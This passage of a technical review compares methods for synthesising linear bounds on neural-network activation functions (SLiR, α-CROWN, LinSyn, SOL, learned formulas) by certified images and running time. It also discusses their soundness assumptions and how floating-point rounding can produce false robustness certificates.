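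| CIFAR, AtanSq | 59 | – | – | 14 | 0 → 3 | 15 → 16 |
| CIFAR, GELU | 60 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 11 → 14 | 20 → 21 |
| CIFAR, LiSHT | 56 | – | – | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| CIFAR, log-log | 39 | 27 | 27 | – | – | 26 → 28 |
| CIFAR, Mish | 60 | – | – | 19 | 0 → 1 | 19 → 20 |
| CIFAR, Swish | 61 | 24 | 23 | 23 | 2 → 5 | 23 → 23 |

Kern and colleagues copied the SOL results from Biktairov and Deshmukh and ran the other methods themselves. Their results from these runs agree well with those in the original papers. On MNIST, the learned formulas certified exactly the shares that Paulsen and Wang reported in 2022.

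Kern and colleagues mark most of the dashes as functions that the tool does not support, but this label seems to apply to the available programs and results rather than the methods. Biktairov and Deshmukh list Mish among the functions that SOL can bound, and nothing in the learned-formula method rules out log-log. For α-CROWN, the log-log computation produced undefined values.

### Composed bounds

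In the α-CROWN column, the GELU results use a dedicated rule that experts derived by hand, while the results for Swish, Mish, LiSHT and AtanSq use bounds composed from elementary operations.

Composition did badly on these four functions, and optimizing the slopes didn't make up for its poor set of candidate lines. For Swish on MNIST, it certified 34 images at first and 47 after optimization, whereas SLiR certified 76 with its initial synthesized lines. Those initial lines certified more images than the optimized composed lines on every network where both produced results, except CIFAR LiSHT, where both certified none.

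For LiSHT, $x \cdot \tanh(x)$, composition gives a loose lower bound that α-CROWN's optimizer can't fully tighten. LiSHT is never negative, so on $[-2, 2]$ the horizontal line at zero is a sound lower bound. Composition instead bounds the product of $x$ and $z = \tanh(x)$ over the whole rectangle with $x$ from −2 to 2 and $z$ from −0.964 to 0.964. At the corner $x = 2$, $z = -0.964$, the product is −1.928, although LiSHT never reaches that point. Both lower planes available to α-CROWN equal −1.928 at the centre of the rectangle, and so does every weighted average of them. The optimizer can therefore tilt the composed lower line but can't raise it above −1.928 at $x = 0$, where LiSHT is 0. On the MNIST network, α-CROWN certified 9 images and SLiR certified 86.

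Composed bounds would probably have done better in the missing log-log results. In Biktairov and Deshmukh's experiments with log-log activations, composed bounds certified 23 CIFAR images, compared with 26 for SLiR's initial lines, but no MNIST images.

### Hand-derived bounds

GELU gives the clearest comparison because all three kinds of bounds have been tried on the same MNIST network. Composed bounds certified one image in 2022. The hand-derived rule now certifies 64 before optimization, and the four synthesis methods certify between 70 and 73. On CIFAR, the corresponding numbers are 0, 11, and 19 or 20. So the hand-derived rule achieves most of the improvement over composition, but synthesis does slightly better using only GELU's definition and a few numerical limits.

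Kern and colleagues show several intervals on which the dedicated rule starts with GELU lines that enclose more area than SLiR's. After optimization, SLiR still verified more images than α-CROWN, with 75 against 70 on MNIST and 21 against 14 on CIFAR. Yet when an interval contains zero, both methods choose from essentially the same lines, the chord above the curve and tangents to its convex middle part below. The difference may therefore come from the starting slopes and from how far the optimizer can move them in 20 steps. Kern and colleagues did not report longer runs that would test this.

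The next table adds α-CROWN's results for the three six-layer MNIST networks with sigmoid, tanh and ELU activations. The sigmoid and tanh networks come from ERAN, an established benchmark collection.

| Activation | α-CROWN | SLiR, exact offsets | SLiR, piecewise linear envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 27 → 33 | 29 → 33 | 29 → 31 |
| Tanh | 10 → 20 | 16 → 21 | 16 → 21 |
| ELU | not supported | 62 → 64 | 62 → 64 |

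For sigmoid, SLiR ties if it uses the formula for the critical points and does worse by two images if it uses the general method. For tanh, the hand-derived lines do much worse than SLiR's at first but almost as well by the end. There was no competing method for ELU.

The hand-derived lines for tanh start out loose. Kern and colleagues give an example in which α-CROWN's initial pair encloses an area of 7.48 and SLiR's encloses 4.54, but they don't explain the difference. A likely explanation is the endpoint rule, which CROWN uses when the interval contains zero. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this rule.

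For tanh on $[-1, 4.5]$, the endpoint rule gives an upper line that passes through the curve's left endpoint and touches the curve near $x = 0.46$. Its slope is 0.816, so it reaches 3.73 at the right endpoint, although tanh never exceeds 1. The tangent at the midpoint, 1.75, is also sound and reaches only 1.25 there. The best lower line is the chord in both cases. The upper and lower lines enclose an area of 7.50 with the endpoint rule and 4.52 with the midpoint tangent, very close to the two areas that Kern and colleagues report.

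Henriksen and Lomuscio had published the better rule in 2020, so hand derivation itself is not the cause. The endpoint rule is fine for intervals roughly symmetric about zero but poor for lopsided ones. SLiR avoids the problem by searching directly for a small area instead of assuming where the line should touch. α-CROWN can move the touching point to the right once it starts optimizing, which explains why most of its disadvantage on tanh then disappears.

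König and colleagues also found that CROWN's touching points could be improved. CROWN moves each point as close to zero as soundness allows. Their program instead uses one starting point and one multiplier for the whole network, and repeatedly multiplies each neuron's touching point until its tangent is sound. An automatic configuration tool tries 150 combinations of the two values for each image and keeps the one that gives the best output bound.

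The output bounds improved by 25% on average, but only a few more images were certified. Across 16 combinations of network and perturbation size, with 100 images each, the number of certified images rose from 252 to 260. The average includes one combination where the bounds improved by 184% and the number of certified images rose from zero to one.

The only earlier test against expert-designed bounds, in which Paulsen and Wang compared LinSyn with POPQORN on an LSTM, had slightly favoured the experts.

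### Differences among the synthesis methods

The choice of synthesis method makes little difference to a verifier on Swish, GELU and log-log. Before optimization, the best and worst methods differ by at most three images on any of the six networks. This is expected, because all four methods are designed to minimize the enclosed area and come close to the minimum on these functions.

On MNIST, the learned formulas certified 35 fewer images than SLiR's initial lines for Mish and 70 fewer for LiSHT. Kern and colleagues attribute the loose lines for Mish to large shared shifts and badly predicted tangent points. They show no examples for LiSHT, so the cause of the shortfall there remains unclear. For AtanSq, the learned formulas certified only two fewer images.

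LiSHT also appears to be the source of the SLiR paper's headline claim that the method verifies "up to 7.8×" more properties than the state of the art. Kern and colleagues do not say where the number comes from, but 86 divided by 11 is 7.8, and the next largest ratio between SLiR and the best earlier method tested on the same network is 2.4, for Mish on MNIST. For Swish, the ratio is 1 on MNIST and slightly below 1 on CIFAR, where SOL certified one more image.

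The 7.8 figure also depends on which methods were compared. Neither LinSyn nor SOL has a result for LiSHT. SLiR certified 81 images with its initial lines, which are chosen for the same objective as LinSyn's and SOL's, so those two methods would probably have come close to that number. SLiR's final result of 86 is about 6% higher than 81.

SLiR adds optimization to the earlier synthesis methods, and how much this helped varied greatly. Over the six MNIST networks, it raised the number of certified images from 333 to 360, with log-log and AtanSq accounting for 16 of the 27 additional images. Over the six CIFAR networks, the number rose only from 103 to 108, although 335 images had survived the attack and were candidates for certification.

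Kern and colleagues suggest that the pre-activation intervals were wider on MNIST, which gives the optimizer more slopes to choose from. For the sigmoid on $[-1, 3.5]$, for example, the useful slopes of the upper line run from 0.028 to 0.236, but on $[1, 1.5]$ only from 0.149 to 0.197. On a narrow interval, the smallest-area line is already close to every other line worth trying. Kern and colleagues did not report the interval widths, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

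On the LiSHT network for CIFAR, the attack failed on 56 images, and none of the methods tried (the learned formulas, α-CROWN and SLiR) certified any of them. The attack may have missed misclassifications for some of these images, but the failure to certify any of the 56 suggests that single-neuron lines are too loose for this network, even when a program chooses them well.

### Running time and code

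Kern and colleagues ran everything on four processor cores. The table gives the total time in seconds for three of the functions.

| Network | Learned formula | LinSyn | α-CROWN, initial | α-CROWN, optimized | SLiR, initial | SLiR, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GELU | 183 | 1,345 | 7 | 3,488 | 647 | 5,794 |
| MNIST, Mish | 140 | – | 45 | 16,172 | 857 | 6,213 |
| MNIST, Swish | 115 | 1,338 | 10 | 3,959 | 567 | 5,860 |
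| CIFAR, GELU | 263 | 1,803 | 14 | 19,465 | 466 | 17,880 |
| CIFAR, Mish | 222 | – | 451 | 76,707 | 462 | 18,806 |
| CIFAR, Swish | 182 | 1,747 | 15 | 16,339 | 434 | 18,372 |

α-CROWN computes its initial bounds much faster than SLiR, usually by a factor of 30 or more. SLiR has to build its envelopes for each image and then search for good starting slopes. After optimization the difference is small. Kern and colleagues describe SLiR as only 1.4 to 1.9 times slower than α-CROWN on MNIST, apart from Mish, and this range fits the optimized runs, not the initial ones.

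On Mish, α-CROWN was by far the slower of the two. Its optimized run on CIFAR took 76,707 seconds (more than 21 hours) and certified one image. Composition splits Mish into many elementary operations, each acting like an extra layer, and the computation needed for back-substitution grows with the square of the number of layers.

The learned formulas were the fastest synthesis method in every case, not counting the hours of computation needed to produce them. LinSyn's times are the least reliable, because Kern and colleagues had to replace its parallel-processing library before it would run. Three papers have reported different LinSyn times for Swish on MNIST (796, 410 and 1,338 seconds) but the same number of certified images, so speed comparisons across papers are much less trustworthy than comparisons of certified images.

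For the sigmoid network, α-CROWN took 16 seconds to compute its initial bounds, while SLiR took 205 seconds with exact offsets and 257 with the envelope. In the exact case, proving the lines sound can't take up most of that time, since each offset needs only a few evaluations. SLiR also runs 100 steps of gradient descent to find each set of starting slopes. S-shaped functions don't need this search, because Henriksen and Lomuscio's rule leads directly to the smallest-area line. ELU in its standard form doesn't need it either, because it is convex.

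SLiR's optimization is slow for the number of additional images it certifies. It added roughly 20 minutes of running time per additional certified image on MNIST and nearly six hours on CIFAR. A user with many CIFAR-like images to check would do better to stop at the initial lines, which certified 103 images in under an hour in total.

SLiR takes longer to run but less work to program, with 154 lines of bounding code against α-CROWN's 1,340. Line counts are a rough measure of that work, and they leave out the mathematics done before coding. This omission probably favours α-CROWN, because each of its rules needs a case analysis.

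### Settings nobody has compared

The comparison covers only bounds computed without interval splitting, whereas the strongest verifiers use splitting. α-CROWN is usually the bounding step in α,β-CROWN, which splits whatever remains unproved, and GenBaB, by Shi and colleagues, extends this approach to general functions. On one of their GELU networks, splitting nearly doubled the number of verified instances, a much larger gain than slope optimization achieved on any GELU network in this comparison.

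Splitting could narrow the gap between composed and synthesized bounds, since composition loses much less on short intervals. It would also change the running times, because each split creates new intervals for which LinSyn and SOL would have to prove new lines. The learned formulas would only need another lookup, and SLiR could in principle keep its envelopes, because an envelope valid over a range is valid over every part of it. GenBaB's table of split points would have to be rebuilt for each method, because it depends on the area between that method's lines.

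The comparison is also limited to networks with at most 5,376 neurons that need bounds. Kern and colleagues tested none of the language models or Vision Transformers that motivate their work. Transformers also multiply the values of different neurons, which SLiR's method does not address because it is designed for functions of one variable. Shi and colleagues verified small Vision Transformers using hand-written rules for such operations.

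The experiment uses only one trained network and one perturbation size for each combination of function and dataset, so it can't separate the difficulty of an activation function from the peculiarities of one network. That uncertainty is large for LiSHT, where SLiR certified 86 images on the MNIST network and none on the CIFAR one. Kern and colleagues also didn't run the tools on graphics processors, for which α-CROWN was designed and which could change the ranking by speed.

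## What the soundness checks prove and what they assume

Every image certification in these comparisons relies on the claim that no bounding line crosses the curve it bounds. Each method supports this claim differently and relies on different assumptions. The last column of the table lists steps that can fail without making a line unsound.

| Method | What establishes soundness | What the user must trust | What can go wrong harmlessly |
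|---|---|---|---|
| Composed bounds (auto_LiRPA) | A sound rule for each operation | The proof and code of every rule | The choice among a rule's sound lines |
| LinSyn | dReal's answer for each line | dReal | The fit and the local optimizer |
| Learned formulas | IbexOpt's upper limit for each box | IbexOpt and the lookup code | The template and the predicted tangent point |
| SOL | A gap check in every cell | The Lipschitz constants | The placement of the samples |
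| SLiR, envelope | Piyavskii's limit for each piece | The Lipschitz constants | The chords and the slope |
| SLiR, exact offsets | A comparison of endpoints and critical points | The formula for the critical points | The slope |

### Harmless guesses and harmful ones

A line's slope can safely come from samples, a neural network or an optimizer that stops too early, as long as the program proves that the final offset is sound. This is because a bad slope only makes the line looser.

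SOL is nearly an exception to this pattern because its simpler gap rule, $2L\delta$, assumes that the fitted line is no steeper than the Lipschitz constant $L$. Biktairov and Deshmukh derive this limit on steepness from the premise that the line solves the discrete problem, so a faulty solver could invalidate the check. Replacing $2L$ with the sum of $L$ and the line's actual steepness would remove the dependence on the solver.

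A proved shift can still produce an unsound bound if the proof relies on a false assumption. This mistake is easy to make with parameterized Swish, $x \cdot \sigma(\beta x)$, because its steepest slope is 1.10 for every positive $\beta$, but the limit on how fast the slope changes, $L_2$, is $0.5\beta$. If a user sets $\beta = 10$ and leaves $L_2$ at 0.5, SOL accepts the line $0.5x + 0.0731$ as an upper bound on $[-0.2, 0.2]$ with two cells and a tolerance of 0.02. At $x = 0.2$, the line is at 0.1731, below the function's value of 0.1762. With the correct value, $L_2 = 5$, SOL would have split the cells again.

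The constants therefore need their own proof. Interval arithmetic on the derivative could supply one, and a program would have to run it only once per function. Kern and colleagues ask the user for local slope limits that are never too small, but their list of settings includes "local Lipschitz constant estimation". They don't say how they would prove such an estimate correct. For exact offsets, the corresponding weak point is the list of critical points.

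The learned formulas are the only rules here that a program proved sound for every interval in a range. People proved auto_LiRPA's rules and SLiR's critical-point formulas on paper. A solver could in principle check those too. For example, the claim that GELU's chord is an upper line on every interval containing zero can be written as a single formula in $l$, $u$ and $x$.

dReal would probably fail to confirm that formula as it stands. The chord meets the curve at both endpoints, which leaves none of the slack that dReal needs. Raising the chord by a small constant would make the rule provable. A rule with no slack at all needs an algebraic argument.

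### Sampling without a proof

LinSyn, SOL, SLiR and the learned formulas all run inside auto_LiRPA, so their certificates also depend on its back-substitution and pre-activation intervals being correct. If an interval is too narrow, a line that is sound on it may not bound the activation function at inputs outside it that the neuron can receive.

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, accept this risk to get tighter bounds. Their system, PT-LiRPA, sends random allowed inputs through the network and uses the smallest and largest sums observed at each neuron as its interval. This interval can't extend beyond the true one, so the lines become tighter. At a stated confidence of at least 99%, PT-LiRPA certified perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods did.

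The basic guarantee has two parts: with probability $\psi$, the sampled interval is correct for at least a fraction $R$ of the allowed inputs. Marzari and colleagues give

$$\psi = 1 - R^n$$

for $n$ samples, so 459 samples would be enough for $\psi = R = 0.99$. This formula is correct for one end of the interval, but they apply it to both ends together. A single sample shows the mistake. It produces an interval of zero width, which normally covers almost no inputs, yet the formula promises that it covers half of them with probability one half.

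For both ends, the probability is

$$1 - nR^{n-1} + (n-1)R^n ,$$

which is only about 94% for 459 samples. Reaching 99% takes 662. The requirement also grows quickly when the guarantee has to cover every neuron at once. For the 2,608 neurons of the MNIST networks in the earlier comparisons, their own formula asks for about 3.3 million samples per neuron.

Even a correct statement about 99% of inputs is weak evidence against an attacker. Consider a neuron that adds up 784 pixels, each free to move by 8/255 in either direction. The sum can change by up to 24.6 each way. For random inputs, however, the changes mostly cancel, and the standard deviation is only about 0.5. Three million samples would typically reach about 2.5, a tenth of the true limit. The missing inputs are those where every pixel moves as far as possible in the most harmful direction, which is where attacks look. (In this first-layer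 example the exact interval is easy to compute, but in deeper layers it isn't.)

Marzari and colleagues recognize that the basic guarantee does not limit how far an unseen value can fall outside the interval. They estimate that distance with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima and minima, but the estimate again holds only with a certain probability. They present PT-LiRPA as a complement to formal verification methods, for cases where those methods give no answer. That seems the right use for it, because its certificates do not guarantee the same thing as those of LinSyn or SLiR. SOL does not use an SMT solver, although they group it with LinSyn as a method that certifies its lines with one.

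### How rounding breaks a line

The proofs behind the other methods are about real numbers, whereas computers store numbers with limited precision. The composed upper line for Swish on $[-1.5, 5.5]$ shows why this matters. Its unrounded form is about $0.8216x + 0.9588$, and it meets the curve exactly at $x = -1.5$. Paulsen and Wang print it as

$$0.825x + 0.96 .$$

At $x = -1.5$, the printed upper line is below Swish: the line gives −0.2775, and Swish is −0.2736. Both printed coefficients are larger than the unrounded ones, but because $x$ is negative there, the larger slope lowers the line by 0.0051, while the larger offset raises it by only 0.0012. The line is too low only on the first 0.0045 of an interval seven units wide, so the error would be invisible in a plot and easy to miss by sampling.

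Outward rounding fixes this by rounding every result in the direction that keeps the bound valid. For an upper line, it always rounds the offset up. It rounds the slope up if $x$ is never negative on the interval and down if $x$ is never positive. If the interval contains both negative and positive values, rounding the slope in either direction lowers the line on one side of zero, so the offset has to increase enough to compensate.

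Hongthong and Kearfott, in *Rigorous Linear Overestimators and Underestimators*, give a formula for that case. Let $\lfloor m \rfloor$ and $\lceil m \rceil$ be the exact slope $m$ rounded down and up. If $l$ is negative and closer to zero than $u$, a safe upper line has slope $\lceil m \rceil$ and offset

$$\big\lceil\, b - (\lceil m \rceil - \lfloor m \rfloor)\, l \,\big\rceil .$$

For Swish, rounding both coefficients up to three decimals gives $0.822x + 0.959$, which is slightly too low at $x = -1.5$. The formula gives $0.822x + 0.961$, which lies above the unrounded line at both endpoints and therefore everywhere between them. A computer does the same with binary digits.

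Their work comes from global optimization, where programs search for the lowest value of a function by discarding regions that can't contain it. These programs split a formula into elementary operations and enclose each one between lines, much as auto_LiRPA does. If rounding makes a lower bound slightly too high, the program may discard the region that contains the lowest value.

Hongthong and Kearfott credit Neumaier and Shcherbina, and separately Jansson, with showing how to get a guaranteed bound from an approximate solution of a linear program. That guarantee applies to the linear program as stored in the computer, so the stored lines must also be sound. Borradaile and Van Hentenryck had developed a theory of safe rounding for lines, which Hongthong and Kearfott extended to powers, exponentials, logarithms, square roots and quotients.

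Their treatment of odd powers, such as $x^3$, would also work for S-shaped activation functions, where a program can likewise only approximate the touching points. They locate the touching point with Newton's method, then use an interval version of the method to compute a small box that must contain it. They then draw the line through whichever corner of the box is safe. They expected these precautions to add little to the total computation.

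Methods that can bound a function with any slope can round the slope first, compute the offset for the rounded slope, and then round only the offset up. This is simpler because it needs no separate cases for positive and negative $x$.

### The margin each method leaves

Neither Biktairov and Deshmukh nor Kern and colleagues discuss outward rounding. Whether their lines are still sound bounds after rounding therefore depends on how much slack the methods happen to leave and on the precision of the arithmetic, which is about 16 significant digits in double precision and about seven in single precision, PyTorch's default.

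LinSyn normally leaves a gap of about $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ between the line and the curve, which is ample for rounding error in double precision. In single precision, rounding a slope slightly above 1 can change it by $6 \times 10^{-8}$, which moves the line by the whole gap at $x = 20$.

SOL's slack, the amount by which the line's height at the midpoint exceeds the lowest sound height, depends on the tolerance $\varepsilon$. On an interval of width 7 with $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, the slack is at most $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$. Storing an offset between 0.5 and 1 in single precision can introduce an error of $3 \times 10^{-8}$, enough to push the line below the curve. The possible slack is ten thousand times larger with $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$, which makes this the safest setting against rounding as well as the fastest.

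SLiR's exact offsets have no slack, because the line touches the curve. The bounds hold in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic an offset that rounds down is too low. The envelope usually has more slack, because Piyavskii's method overestimates the maximum. For the learned formulas, IbexOpt accounts for rounding when it computes the shift, but its proof does not cover the verifier's later evaluation of the slope and offset in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

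Loosening SOL's tolerance hardly changed the number of certified images, so deliberately raising every upper line by a small margin, say $10^{-5}$, should have just as little effect. This margin would protect the lines but not the back-substitution that follows, which adds up thousands of products and rounds at every step.

### False certificates from existing verifiers

Numerical error has produced false certificates in practice. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that turns the whole robustness question into an optimization problem and solves it with Gurobi. MIPVerify relies on Gurobi's answer as its proof, whereas LinSyn does not.

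They used robustly trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR and searched for false certificates in three steps:

1. They changed the brightness of a correctly classified image until MIPVerify could only just certify it.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the allowed perturbation that came closest to a misclassification.
3. They made random changes of at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to the pixels of that perturbed image, staying within the allowed limits, until the network program misclassified it.

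The search succeeded against all five PyTorch convolution programs tested, on both processors and graphics cards. These programs perform the same mathematical operation but round differently, so each needed its own search. The images were tuned to be extremely close to the decision boundary. An ordinary image whose top score is well ahead of the others would not be affected, but a certificate is supposed to hold for every allowed input.

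Jia and Rinard also obtained wrong results from CROWN, in a setting where the attacker can choose the network's weights and architecture. This matters for synthesized bounds because auto_LiRPA builds on CROWN's back-substitution. However, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, list CROWN and its successors among the methods that account for floating-point error and correctly bound the exact output. The failure Jia and Rinard demonstrated is stronger evidence than this general description, so it is not safe to assume that auto_LiRPA rounds outward.

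Szász and colleagues point out that a verifier that correctly bounds the exact mathematical network may not bound the floating-point program that runs. In single precision, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 when evaluated left to right, because $2^{24} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$. Double precision gives 1, and so does single precision if the two large numbers cancel first. Graphics cards may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

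To test verifiers for this, they built MNIST networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or on the order of additions. Such a network normally classifies 98.11% of test images correctly, but only 0.11% when the hidden behaviour is active. A verifier that covered every possible way of running the network would certify none of the images, so any certificate counts as an error. They tried ten set-ups of eight verifiers on 100 images:

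| Test network | Set-ups that certified nothing | Set-ups that gave false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to precision | 0 | 10 |
| Sensitive to order, easiest | 10 | 0 |
| Sensitive to order, harder | 4 | 6 |
| Sensitive to order, hardest | 0 | 10 |

The failures included every set-up of β-CROWN, the splitting method that GenBaB draws on. The hardest test is somewhat artificial, because its hidden behaviour did not appear in any of the eight computing environments that Szász and colleagues tried. They argue that a verifier should cover this behaviour anyway, because nobody can list all the orders of operations a complex system might use. The precision test is harder to dismiss, because switching between single and double precision is routine.

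They also reran a 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues that exploits numerical errors in a verifier's optimizer. It succeeded against MIPVerify and two other verifiers that rely on optimization, but failed against DeepPoly, DeepZ and the double-precision CROWN variants. This supports keeping optimizers out of the final proof step, but it doesn't show that the verifiers it failed against handle all rounding correctly.

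These test networks were all designed to deceive verifiers, and none of the experiments on synthesized bounds used such networks. Rounding probably changed few of the counts in those experiments, because it matters only when the computed lead is almost zero. The risk is greater for someone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source.

Bound propagation can be sound for the program that runs if it uses the same order of operations and rounding rules as that program. Szász and colleagues prove this for sums, and also that a different order can fail. An alternative is to use networks with fixed-point numbers, whose rounding error has a known limit.

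### Two functions called GELU

A proof can also cover a different function from the one the network computes. For example, GELU's exact form, $x \cdot \Phi(x)$, and its tanh approximation differ most near $x = \pm 2.7$, by about 0.00047. That difference is roughly 400 times LinSyn's safety margin and almost five times the error that SLiR allows in its chords.

On the interval $[2.2, 3.2]$, for instance, GELU is concave, so the best upper line for the exact form is the tangent at 2.7. At that point the line and the exact function both equal 2.69064, but the tanh approximation equals 2.69111, which is above the line. The bound is therefore unsound for a network that computes the approximation, even if the proof for the exact form is correct.

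This mismatch may affect the published comparisons. Kern and colleagues define GELU by the exact form, but they tested SLiR on networks trained by Paulsen and Wang, who define it by the approximation. Neither paper mentions the difference. If the networks compute the approximation, SLiR's GELU certificates apply to slightly different networks from the ones tested. The number of certified images would probably change little, because the two bounding lines are usually much further apart than 0.00047. Moving each upper line up and each lower line down by 0.0005 would make the bounds hold for both forms, provided a solver confirmed that the forms never differ by more than that.
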